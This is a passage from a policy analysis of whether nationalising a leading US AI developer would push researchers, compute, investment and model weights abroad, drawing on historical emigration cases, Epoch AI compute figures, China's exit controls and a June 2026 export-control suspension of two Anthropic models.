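The other rows show that the shift from the United States to China in the first two rows was mostly not migration. Multiplying the share of researchers who took their first degree in China by the share of those graduates who work there gives the home-grown part of China's workforce, which was about 26% of all elite researchers in 2022 and 39% in 2025. So nearly everyone in China's 41% studied there first, and hardly any came from abroad. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) likewise reports that special visas and research grants have attracted few foreign researchers.

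The same figures give a rough breakdown of the 13-point increase. Growth in the number of Chinese graduates between 2022 and 2025 would have added about six points on its own, and their greater tendency to stay in China would have added between five and six. The remaining point or so comes from the two changes together. About half of China's gain therefore reflects how many researchers it now educates, which no American policy on company ownership would change.

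The United States also continued to gain people from elsewhere. Ma and Yang calculate that it had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in their 2025 sample, counting moves since each researcher's first degree, while China had a net loss of 1,729. The United States kept 89% of its graduates, and the share of its elite researchers educated in China rose by four percentage points.

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese graduates stay at home because China's AI industry offers more jobs and because American visa rules have become stricter, particularly for graduate students in science and technology. Both explanations are reasonable, but the study cannot separate them. It compares two groups of authors three years apart and does not follow individuals or ask them why they moved. The 2022 sample was also much smaller. Publishing at a conference is also a poor guide to who works on secret frontier models.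 The largest employer of these authors was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but part of that change could be because American companies now publish less.

An earlier MacroPolo sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people who had taken first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed these 100 people and found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were in other countries.

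Those six years included long visa delays, the pandemic and a series of espionage prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the US government had racially profiled them. Even so, only about 2% of the group left American institutions for other countries each year. If a takeover tripled that rate, about 7% would leave each year. That loss would be harmful but gradual, and this group probably has better opportunities in China than most other researchers in America do.

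Averages can hide the departures that matter most, though, so anyone estimating what other countries would gain from a takeover would have to consider who left as well as how many. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest with published weights. More recently, the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu moved to the Chinese company Tencent, according to the business news site KrASIA.

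Together, the two studies suggest that hostile policies have reduced the number of researchers who come to the United States more than the number who stay. If a takeover had a similar effect, the first sign would be foreign students choosing other countries. This might take years to weaken the company if its current staff stayed.

### Scientists whom governments drove out

The most carefully measured case of scientists leaving a country began on 7 April 1933, when the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent". The order covered German professors because they worked for the state. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) identified all 535 professors and lecturers of chemistry at German and Austrian universities. The authorities had dismissed 93 of them by 1941, of whom 26 found work in the United States and 26 in Britain.

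Moser and colleagues tested whether the 26 émigrés who reached America made Americans more inventive. They compared the 60 categories of US patent in which these émigrés had patented with 106 in which only the other German or Austrian chemists had, counting patents by American inventors but not the émigrés' own. In the émigrés' categories, the average rose from about 149 patents a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other categories, it rose from about 218 to 249. After adjusting for foreign patenting, the age of each category and agreements between companies to pool patents, they estimated that the émigrés' arrival led to about 75 more patents per category each year, an increase of 31%.

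Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigré fields from patents that dismissed chemists had taken out before 1933, when none of them could have been planning around American opportunities. This method gave an increase of 71%. The exact size is uncertain, because many of the yearly effects lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for each field's earlier trend, but the direction of the result was the same across many versions of the analysis.

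Most of the gain came from Americans who entered the émigrés' fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories before. Established inventors did not become noticeably more productive. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, some twenty years after the dismissals. A lead of a few months in AI could disappear long before a foreign country benefited in this way from arriving researchers, although software know-how probably spreads faster than chemical know-how did.

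New arrivals do not always help everyone around them. Moser and colleagues cite the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields came to the United States. This may be because the number of journal pages and other resources did not grow to match. Similarly, an experienced AI researcher who joins a laboratory with too few chips has to compete with colleagues for them.

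The chemists' expulsion shows how much a country can lose by driving out a few dozen talented people, but it is weak evidence about nationalisation. The chemists had worked for the state for their entire careers and left because it persecuted them.

Qian Xuesen's career is closer to what might happen to a foreign AI researcher who failed a security check. Qian came from China to study in the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the Army funded and the California Institute of Technology ran. During the Second World War he advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the authorities accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and revoked the security clearance he needed for most of his work. When he then tried to go to China, officials detained him and stopped him from leaving for five years because his knowledge might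 help a hostile government.

The United States let Qian leave in 1955, while it was negotiating with China over American prisoners. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called the affair the stupidest thing the country ever did. In 1956 Qian took charge of a new Chinese missile research academy. China launched its first domestically built ballistic missile in 1960, tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

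It is hard to say how much later these achievements would have come without Qian, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers in the late 1950s and the 1960 missile copied a Soviet design. Qian probably contributed most by training engineers and organising a programme. A country starting from almost nothing needs that help more than one that already has several strong laboratories, as China does in AI in 2026.

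Qian spent years in a laboratory that depended on military money, and state control did not bother him until he lost his clearance. If a nationalised AI company had to dismiss its Chinese-born staff, it would repeat the step that did the damage in his case, and then banning them from leaving might only delay the consequences. A five-year delay would still be far more useful in AI than in rocketry, because most of what a researcher knows about today's models would be out of date by then.

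### Companies that split in two

The dates of the split at Carl Zeiss, a maker of microscopes and lenses in the German city of Jena, make it a poor test of whether nationalisation drives people away, although it looks at first like the best example. The communist authorities took over the Jena company, while a new Zeiss company grew up in Oberkochen, in West Germany. Knowledge at Wharton describes how Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander used the split as a natural experiment on innovation under socialism and capitalism.

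American troops held Jena in the spring of 1945 but had agreed to hand the area over to the Soviet Union. On 24 and 25 June, just before they withdrew, Army trucks took 126 men from Zeiss and its sister company, the glassmaker Schott, to the west with their families. A company history reproduced by Pacific Rim Camera lists managers, leading scientists, engineers and craftsmen among them. ZEISS's *Geschichte der Standorte* describes the removal of senior staff as a deportation and dates the founding of the Oberkochen company to 1946. The Jena works were nationalised only on 1 July 1948, against what the ZEISS archive calls "the embittered resistance of the workforce".

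An army had therefore moved the people who built the western company three years before the state took over the eastern one. The Soviet authorities meanwhile dismantled much of the Jena factory and took its equipment. According to *In cooperation with science*, a history by the German patent office, the two companies kept working together until 1953, when East Germany stopped the cooperation and arrested some of the Jena employees involved, accusing them of spying. Roughly three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so any later loss of engineers from Jena would be hard to attribute to state ownership of the company.

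The Zeiss case shows that a small group can take an organisation's tacit knowledge with it if its members leave together. The 126 men included people from every level of the work, and the Zeiss Foundation, which owned the company, backed them in the west. An entire AI research team that moved to one well-funded foreign laboratory would resemble them much more closely than a few researchers who resigned one by one and joined different companies.

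The Jena company survived without them. In the 1960s and early 1970s the state invested heavily in it, and it put up one of the largest industrial buildings in Europe. In 1991, after German reunification, it became a subsidiary of the Oberkochen company. By then, four decades of a planned economy had done much more than the events of 1945 to set the two companies apart.

Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, is a more recent case. Its parent company was registered in the Netherlands, but most of its staff worked in Russia. The Russian state had long wanted some control over it. In 2009 Yandex gave the state-owned bank Sberbank a special share that let it veto the sale of large stakes, and a decade later it transferred similar powers to a foundation with close ties to the authorities. Yandex stayed in Moscow and kept growing throughout.

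After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, thousands of Russian technology workers left the country, including many from Yandex. Meanwhile, sanctions cut Yandex off from Western technology and investors, and the government demanded tighter control over news. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian businesses to a group of Russian managers and investors for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. The Russian government required foreign owners leaving the country to sell at no more than half the market value. The state therefore set the terms of the sale, but because the buyers were formally private, it was not strictly a nationalisation.

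About 95% of the group's employees stayed with the Russian businesses. The parent company kept roughly 1,300 people, mostly outside Russia, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out AI computing power from Amsterdam. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy at least $17.4 billion of computing capacity from Nebius over about five years, more than three times the price for which the Russian businesses had been sold.

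Nebius owes much of this to being based outside Russia. It could buy Nvidia's chips and sell to American companies during an AI boom, while sanctions stopped Yandex from doing either. Nebius's engineers had mostly left Russia because of the war, before the forced sale. For more than a decade before that, the state's growing influence over Yandex had caused no comparable exodus. After an American takeover, sanctions would instead favour researchers who stayed, since those who left for China would be moving away from the best supply of chips.

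None of these four cases shows people emigrating mainly because a government took ownership of their employer. Persecution drove out the chemists and Qian, an army moved the Zeiss engineers, and a war led much of Yandex's research staff to move abroad. This does not prove that state ownership is harmless, because nobody has studied a peaceful democracy nationalising a company whose researchers are rich and mobile. But critics who cite these cases are in effect warning about what a government might do alongside a takeover.

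### What keeps researchers where they are

Pay is the most obvious thing a takeover could change. Jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile of ability may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th, and no civil service pays on that scale. Most of the difference comes in shares, which a takeover might make worthless. To keep the staff, a government would have to buy out their shares at a fair price and keep paying market salaries, perhaps through a private contractor. Otherwise, the highest bidders for these researchers would usually be other American companies. Chinese companies are now competing harder, and Stan notes that AI and chip companies there give employees shares to stop them leaving.

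Visa rules also make it risky for foreign researchers to resign. An employee on the common H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another American employer, change status or leave the country, which pushes those who do resign towards domestic competitors. Visas no longer help to retain staff if the government restricts them. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which would make it harder for American companies to replace anyone they lost.

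Families and careers also keep people where they are. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who stayed in America, 40 had become professors and three had founded companies there. Someone with a working partner, children in school and a mortgage may not move to another continent just because they dislike a new owner. Those going to China would also have to consider whether they could leave again, since the Chinese government has restricted the travel of some AI founders.

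The researchers foreign laboratories most want to hire may also be those for whom compute matters most. They work with very large models, and few places outside the United States have enough advanced chips to train such models. Researchers who care more about the work than the money therefore have a strong reason to stay, as long as a private American developer still has chips and is hiring. A single national project would remove that option, so some researchers would reluctantly stay with the project, others would stop working on frontier models, and a minority would go abroad.

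### Does automation weaken the staff's position?

AI developers are trying to automate more of their own research, and the results affect how much a government has to fear from resignations. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

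People chose and delegated the tasks and dealt with the failures, so these numbers do not mean that OpenAI could lose 46% of its researchers without its research suffering. A company may also use automation to attempt more research with the same staff, in which case each departure reduces its output by more than before. Jhallard thinks the last fifty people at a company might keep their bargaining power indefinitely if nobody can automate their judgement, but says even insiders do not know whether this will happen.

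The staff's position may also weaken as models learn to do what previously only experienced researchers could, because some of the researchers' tacit knowledge will in effect have passed into the weights, which a government can seize. Jhallard contrasts a company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives supervise largely automated research. The second resembles a defence contractor, which governments have plenty of experience with, and they can replace an uncooperative executive much more easily than a research team.

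Researchers who leave will also find it harder to stay as productive elsewhere. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A foreign employer would have to provide a similar amount, with models as good as the ones left behind. If it could, a few emigrants might accomplish what used to take a large team. Automation could therefore make each departure less damaging to the old employer but more valuable to a well-equipped rival.

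A company whose agents fail at more than half of such tasks still needs its researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, resignations would be a much smaller threat to a takeover after that date than to one in 2026, provided the government also secured the chips needed to run the automated researchers.

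## Could the chips, money and models move?

Researchers who left a nationalised company for a foreign one would need equipment to train models on. That equipment is much harder to move than the researchers are, and most of it is in the United States.

### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips went. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries.

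Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A government that seized OpenAI would therefore mostly acquire contracts for computing power. If the company then collapsed, the chips would stay in the same data centres, and their owners would look for another customer, probably also American.

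The table shows the three American sites with the most computing power in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It also includes a large Chinese site, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the main Gulf project, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Computing power is in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The last column is a rough estimate of how long a training run of 10^27 operations would take if every chip worked on it at 40% of its top speed. A run of that size is ten times the threshold in the 2023 federal reporting rule.

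| Site | Status | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Days for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Running | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 20 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Running | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 28 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Running | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 35 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Running | 170 MW | 81,000 | 357 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Due December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | 114 |
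| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Due about January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | 14 |

Colossus 2 could do in three weeks what would take Huawei's site a year. Real runs would take longer, because a site rarely gives all its chips to one job. The five largest sites projected by 2028 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are all American. Epoch AI does not find every data centre, and secret Chinese ones would be the easiest to miss.

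A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two. Epoch AI assumes that even a building with its roof on needs about five more months of fitting out. A developer that started building abroad on the day of a takeover would therefore wait far longer than the American lead of about seven months. The record for computing capacity at a single site has also been doubling every seven months. If that continued, a site designed to match today's largest and opened two years later would have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

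### Which foreign sites could take a leading laboratory?

A displaced laboratory could move soon only to a site already under construction, and the strongest candidates are in the Gulf. Stargate UAE is part of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus depends on an agreement between the US and UAE governments, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

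These plans carry a risk of military attack. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. The Emirati authorities are now working on a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Smaller sites would suit answering customers' requests but would be less convenient for a very large training run, which is easier when the chips are close together.

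Europe and the rest of Asia have less compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, and mentions planned sites of several hundred megawatts in Malaysia, Japan and Australia. A 400 MW site with chips like those planned for Abu Dhabi could complete the run in the table in about two months. These places could therefore host serious work eventually, but not enough to replace a leading American developer.

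Most of these sites also depend on American chip designs, which gives the US government some control over them. US export controls require a government licence before certain technologies go to foreigners. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's, most of which a Taiwanese company manufactures. In October 2023 the government extended its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips to more countries, including the Gulf states. It has generally let allies such as Japan and Germany buy freely, but a rule issued in January 2025 would have imposed licence requirements or quotas on most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, but a later government could write another.

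Stargate UAE's chip supply already depends on American permission. Reported agreements allow about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If the UAE took in researchers fleeing an American takeover, the US government could delay the next shipment.

Some chips reach China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute. Smuggled chips helped established Chinese companies, but well-known American emigrants could hardly rely on them to build a new laboratory in a country that wanted good relations with Washington. The US could not cut off access to China's own chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

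### Spare capacity

Production can move much faster when competitors have spare capacity. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, which the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had run. The company withdrew its staff, and Britain and the major oil companies kept Iranian oil off the market. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq all had room to pump more, and over those two years they together raised output by more than Iran lost. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but buyers were able to do without Iranian oil.

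AI has some room of this kind, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers, so those developers could in principle rent more of it. Little of it is idle, though. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that companies ration subscribers' use because ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

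If customers left a nationalised company, other American developers could rent the chips this freed and take on those customers within weeks. A foreign developer would usually have to find capacity in the 28% of compute outside the United States, more than a third of which is in China. A weaker model is also a poor substitute for a leading one in the most demanding work, unlike Kuwaiti oil, which was a close substitute for Iranian oil.

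### What investors would pay

Fear of seizure lowers the price of a company's shares even if no seizure happens. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and 8% more each year after that, and investors want a return of 12%. They will pay $25 for it, which is 1/(0.12 − 0.08). If they see a 1% chance each year that the government will take the company and pay nothing, the price drops to about $20. If they expect the government to pay half the market value, it drops to about $22, and if they trust it to pay in full, the price does not drop. Fast-growing companies are the most sensitive because so much of their value comes from payments far in the future.

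A fall in price can then lead to further falls. Jhallard puts valuations in early 2026 at about 25 times revenue, which only makes sense if growth continues. Once investors doubt that the company can pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, the price falls further, and all this could happen before the government had taken any chips.

Lenders already charge more when a developer is more likely to default. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines $34.5 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases. Lenders accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of it because the chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover losses if Anthropic defaulted. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. A state guarantee could protect lenders as Broadcom's does, and the US Treasury borrows more cheaply than any AI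 company. The threat of a takeover would therefore raise a developer's borrowing costs, but a completed takeover backed by the state's credit might lower them.

The state would need that credit. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company disclosed in a securities filing on 2 November that it had about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the quarter's rate of $17 billion, though revenue was still growing quickly. A government that bought the shares would not normally become liable for the company's contracts. But if the company stopped paying, it would lose the computing power that made it worth nationalising, and Broadcom and Google, which backs some of the data centre leases, would have to cover part of the lenders' losses.

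The government would also have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which courts usually measure by the market price at the time. The government may also have to cover losses made while it controls the company. It seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate one owner for losses during the seizure. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so even a temporary seizure of an AI company could be expensive.

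Compensation at market value protects investors less than it seems to, because a government can lower that value. Courts seldom treat a new regulation or a lost contract as a taking. Officials could blacklist a company, wait for its valuation to fall and then buy it. Owners of a failing company have even less protection. In 2008 the government took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG as a condition of rescuing it, and shareholders who sued recovered nothing. Senator Sanders's bill would avoid a purchase by calling the transfer of shares a tax, though shareholders would surely challenge it in court as a taking.

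Investors scared off by nationalisation would not necessarily put their money into foreign AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and the American and Chinese governments both restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Much of the money would go to other American developers if they still looked safe, and otherwise to other industries.

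### Copying the weights

Model weights are the easiest asset to move. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy that in under half an hour, and a connection a tenth as fast takes about four and a half hours. Leading developers keep the size of their newest models secret, but even a model ten times larger could be copied over the faster connection in about four and a half hours. American developers also serve some customers from data centres abroad, so copies of their weights are probably already outside the country.

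A copy gives the recipient a model without taking it from the original owner. The displacement rate can't be used here because the immediate domestic loss is zero, but the United States does lose some of its lead.

That loss is partly temporary. Jhallard calls an existing model a depreciating asset that within a year may be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. In the simple model of a lead described earlier, a rival that stole the newest weights would close the seven-month gap at once. If it then returned to its old rate of progress, the gap would grow back to about 2.4 months after half a year and four months after a year, because the rival would have the finished product without the data, code or people needed to make the next one. A rival that used the stolen model to speed up its own research would keep more of the gain.

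A takeover could make theft of the model weights more or less likely. Better security is one argument for nationalisation, but a takeover that angered staff would give those with access to the weights a motive to leak them.

### Manus and the Chinese exit controls

The best example of an AI company moving away from a controlling state is Butterfly Effect, a Chinese company founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. That summer it laid off staff in China and turned Manus into a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

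Manus was able to leave China within months because it mostly built on other companies' models and had no giant training site to leave behind. It probably moved to Singapore both to gain some distance from Beijing and to deal more easily with American investors and suppliers, who face restrictions on working with Chinese companies.

Chinese officials began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after Meta announced it, and in spring 2026 they blocked it on national security grounds, although the seller was in Singapore and the buyer in California. At the beginning of June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). By then the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11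 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, which it said it had to do "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

China's power over a deal between two foreign companies probably came from what they still had to lose there. Meta, for example, earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. The order reversed Manus's sale to Meta but apparently not its move to Singapore.

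The Chinese government has also tightened its control over travel. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign trips by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The article adds that the Manus sale had made officials more afraid of losing people and technology. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on anyone the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, describes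 this as a system of prior approval, not a complete ban, and says it will probably cover more people.

If companies try to leave, the government may also respond by tightening its control of those that stay. The Cairo Review's essay lists offshore computing clusters and foreign ownership structures among the developments that could lead Beijing to take tougher measures against its AI companies.

It is too early to know whether these measures have stopped others from leaving. The September rules had been in force for less than three months by early December, and founders who drop a plan to emigrate do not appear in any statistics. The reversal of the Manus sale must discourage anyone from copying that route, because an American buyer now risks losing the company a few months later. But exit controls work best on people whom officials have already noticed as important. Bloomberg's report suggests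 that ambitious Chinese engineers may now have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. If many chose to leave, China would lose them before officials could tell which ones were important.

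## What happened when foreigners were cut off from a leading model in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and it was the first time Washington had suddenly cut off users of a leading AI model. Anthropic stayed in private hands, but a sudden loss of access is one of the things foreign customers would fear if the government nationalised a developer.

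### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. The public got Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while a small group of organisations that defend computer networks got Mythos, which had fewer. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export control. The government had learned of a way round some of Fable's safeguards and feared that hostile users would exploit it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as minor and disputed that it justified withdrawing the model.

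News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also covered deemed exports, which under US rules include giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a Canadian in Toronto or a French engineer in Texas, or to let its own foreign employees use the models. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

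Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no underlying technology or code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

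On 26 June Lutnick made an exception that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Allies had to wait longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

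Lutnick lifted the controls on both models that day. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for and fix security weaknesses, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models before release. Fable came back on 1 July with a stricter safeguard, which Anthropic admitted would block more harmless requests. The government gained more influence over future releases without buying any shares, which is an example of soft nationalisation.

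### Alarm among allies

Foreign politicians responded within days, mostly by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under their own country's control. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological independence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said "France must have its own tools", according to Mukherjee and Marchandon's Reuters report, *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

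Britain, which Congress had shut out of American atomic research in 1946, reacted similarly. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the central question for British security was now "a question of our AI capability". Al Carns, a member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. They are very unlikely to have come to depend on it in three days, but they could lose a model they had used for a year just as suddenly.

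In February, before the order, India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi where delegates discussed a coalition of "middle powers" that would rely less on the United States and China. There, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI supply chains. Nolan thinks the order may damage that alliance, but quotes no Indian official who says so.

European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not build anything to compete with Fable or Mythos. He would rather Europe secured access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that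 Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that France's Mistral, its best-known developer, has "fallen far behind".

Europe's small share of the world's compute supports Röttger's and Geiping's arguments, at least for the next few years. If governments followed Röttger's advice, the order would end up tying Europe more closely to American developers.

### Did customers go elsewhere?

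The following week, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, Reuters asked several large European companies about the order. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision all said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Siemens, for example, used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen from China as well as Nvidia's Nemotron. Marchandon found that such companies had started spreading their risk before the order, which was making them do so faster.

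The companies were not trying to do without American AI. Cedrik Neike of Siemens said that self-sufficiency was "absolutely not the way to do it", and Renault said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. Cost was one reason for caution. The consulting firm Capgemini told Reuters that European cloud services could cost up to 40% more.

Open-weight models appeal to companies worried about being cut off, because a company can keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever the developer or its government decides. Orange compared running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

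Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, reported a more dramatic response. Its head of AI, Joelle Pineau, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that "the phone has been ringing constantly" with calls from governments, companies and investors, according to osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*. Cohere has a commercial reason to publicise such interest, though, and Pineau named no new contracts and said only that Cohere hoped for extra investment.

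The strongest claim about purchases is that Chinese models took Anthropic's customers while Fable was offline. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, makes this case with data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The table shows traffic by model developer, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

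| Share of tokens on OpenRouter | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent (China) | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by about three percentage points after the week of Fable's release, and Z.ai's rose by more than twice that. But the five Chinese developers' combined share hardly changed, because the other four together lost slightly more than Z.ai gained. Z.ai therefore probably took most of its added share from its Chinese competitors. Despite its smaller share, Anthropic had about a fifth more traffic in the last week of June than in the week before Fable came out, because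 total traffic on OpenRouter was growing.

The timing also suggests that Z.ai's traffic rose because it released a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, at about a tenth of Fable's price. In the three days between the order and that release, traffic to Z.ai's older model was below its usual level, although two of those days were a weekend. If the order had sent developers to Z.ai, some of the increase should have come then. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so its release four days later was not a response to it.

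The data have gaps that make small changes in share hard to trust. The zeros for Z.ai cannot be exactly right, since the post's own daily figures imply a share of nearly 2% in early June. The post also counts about 29 trillion tokens in the week to 15 June, whereas Digital Today, a South Korean news site, gives OpenRouter's total as 47.1 trillion.

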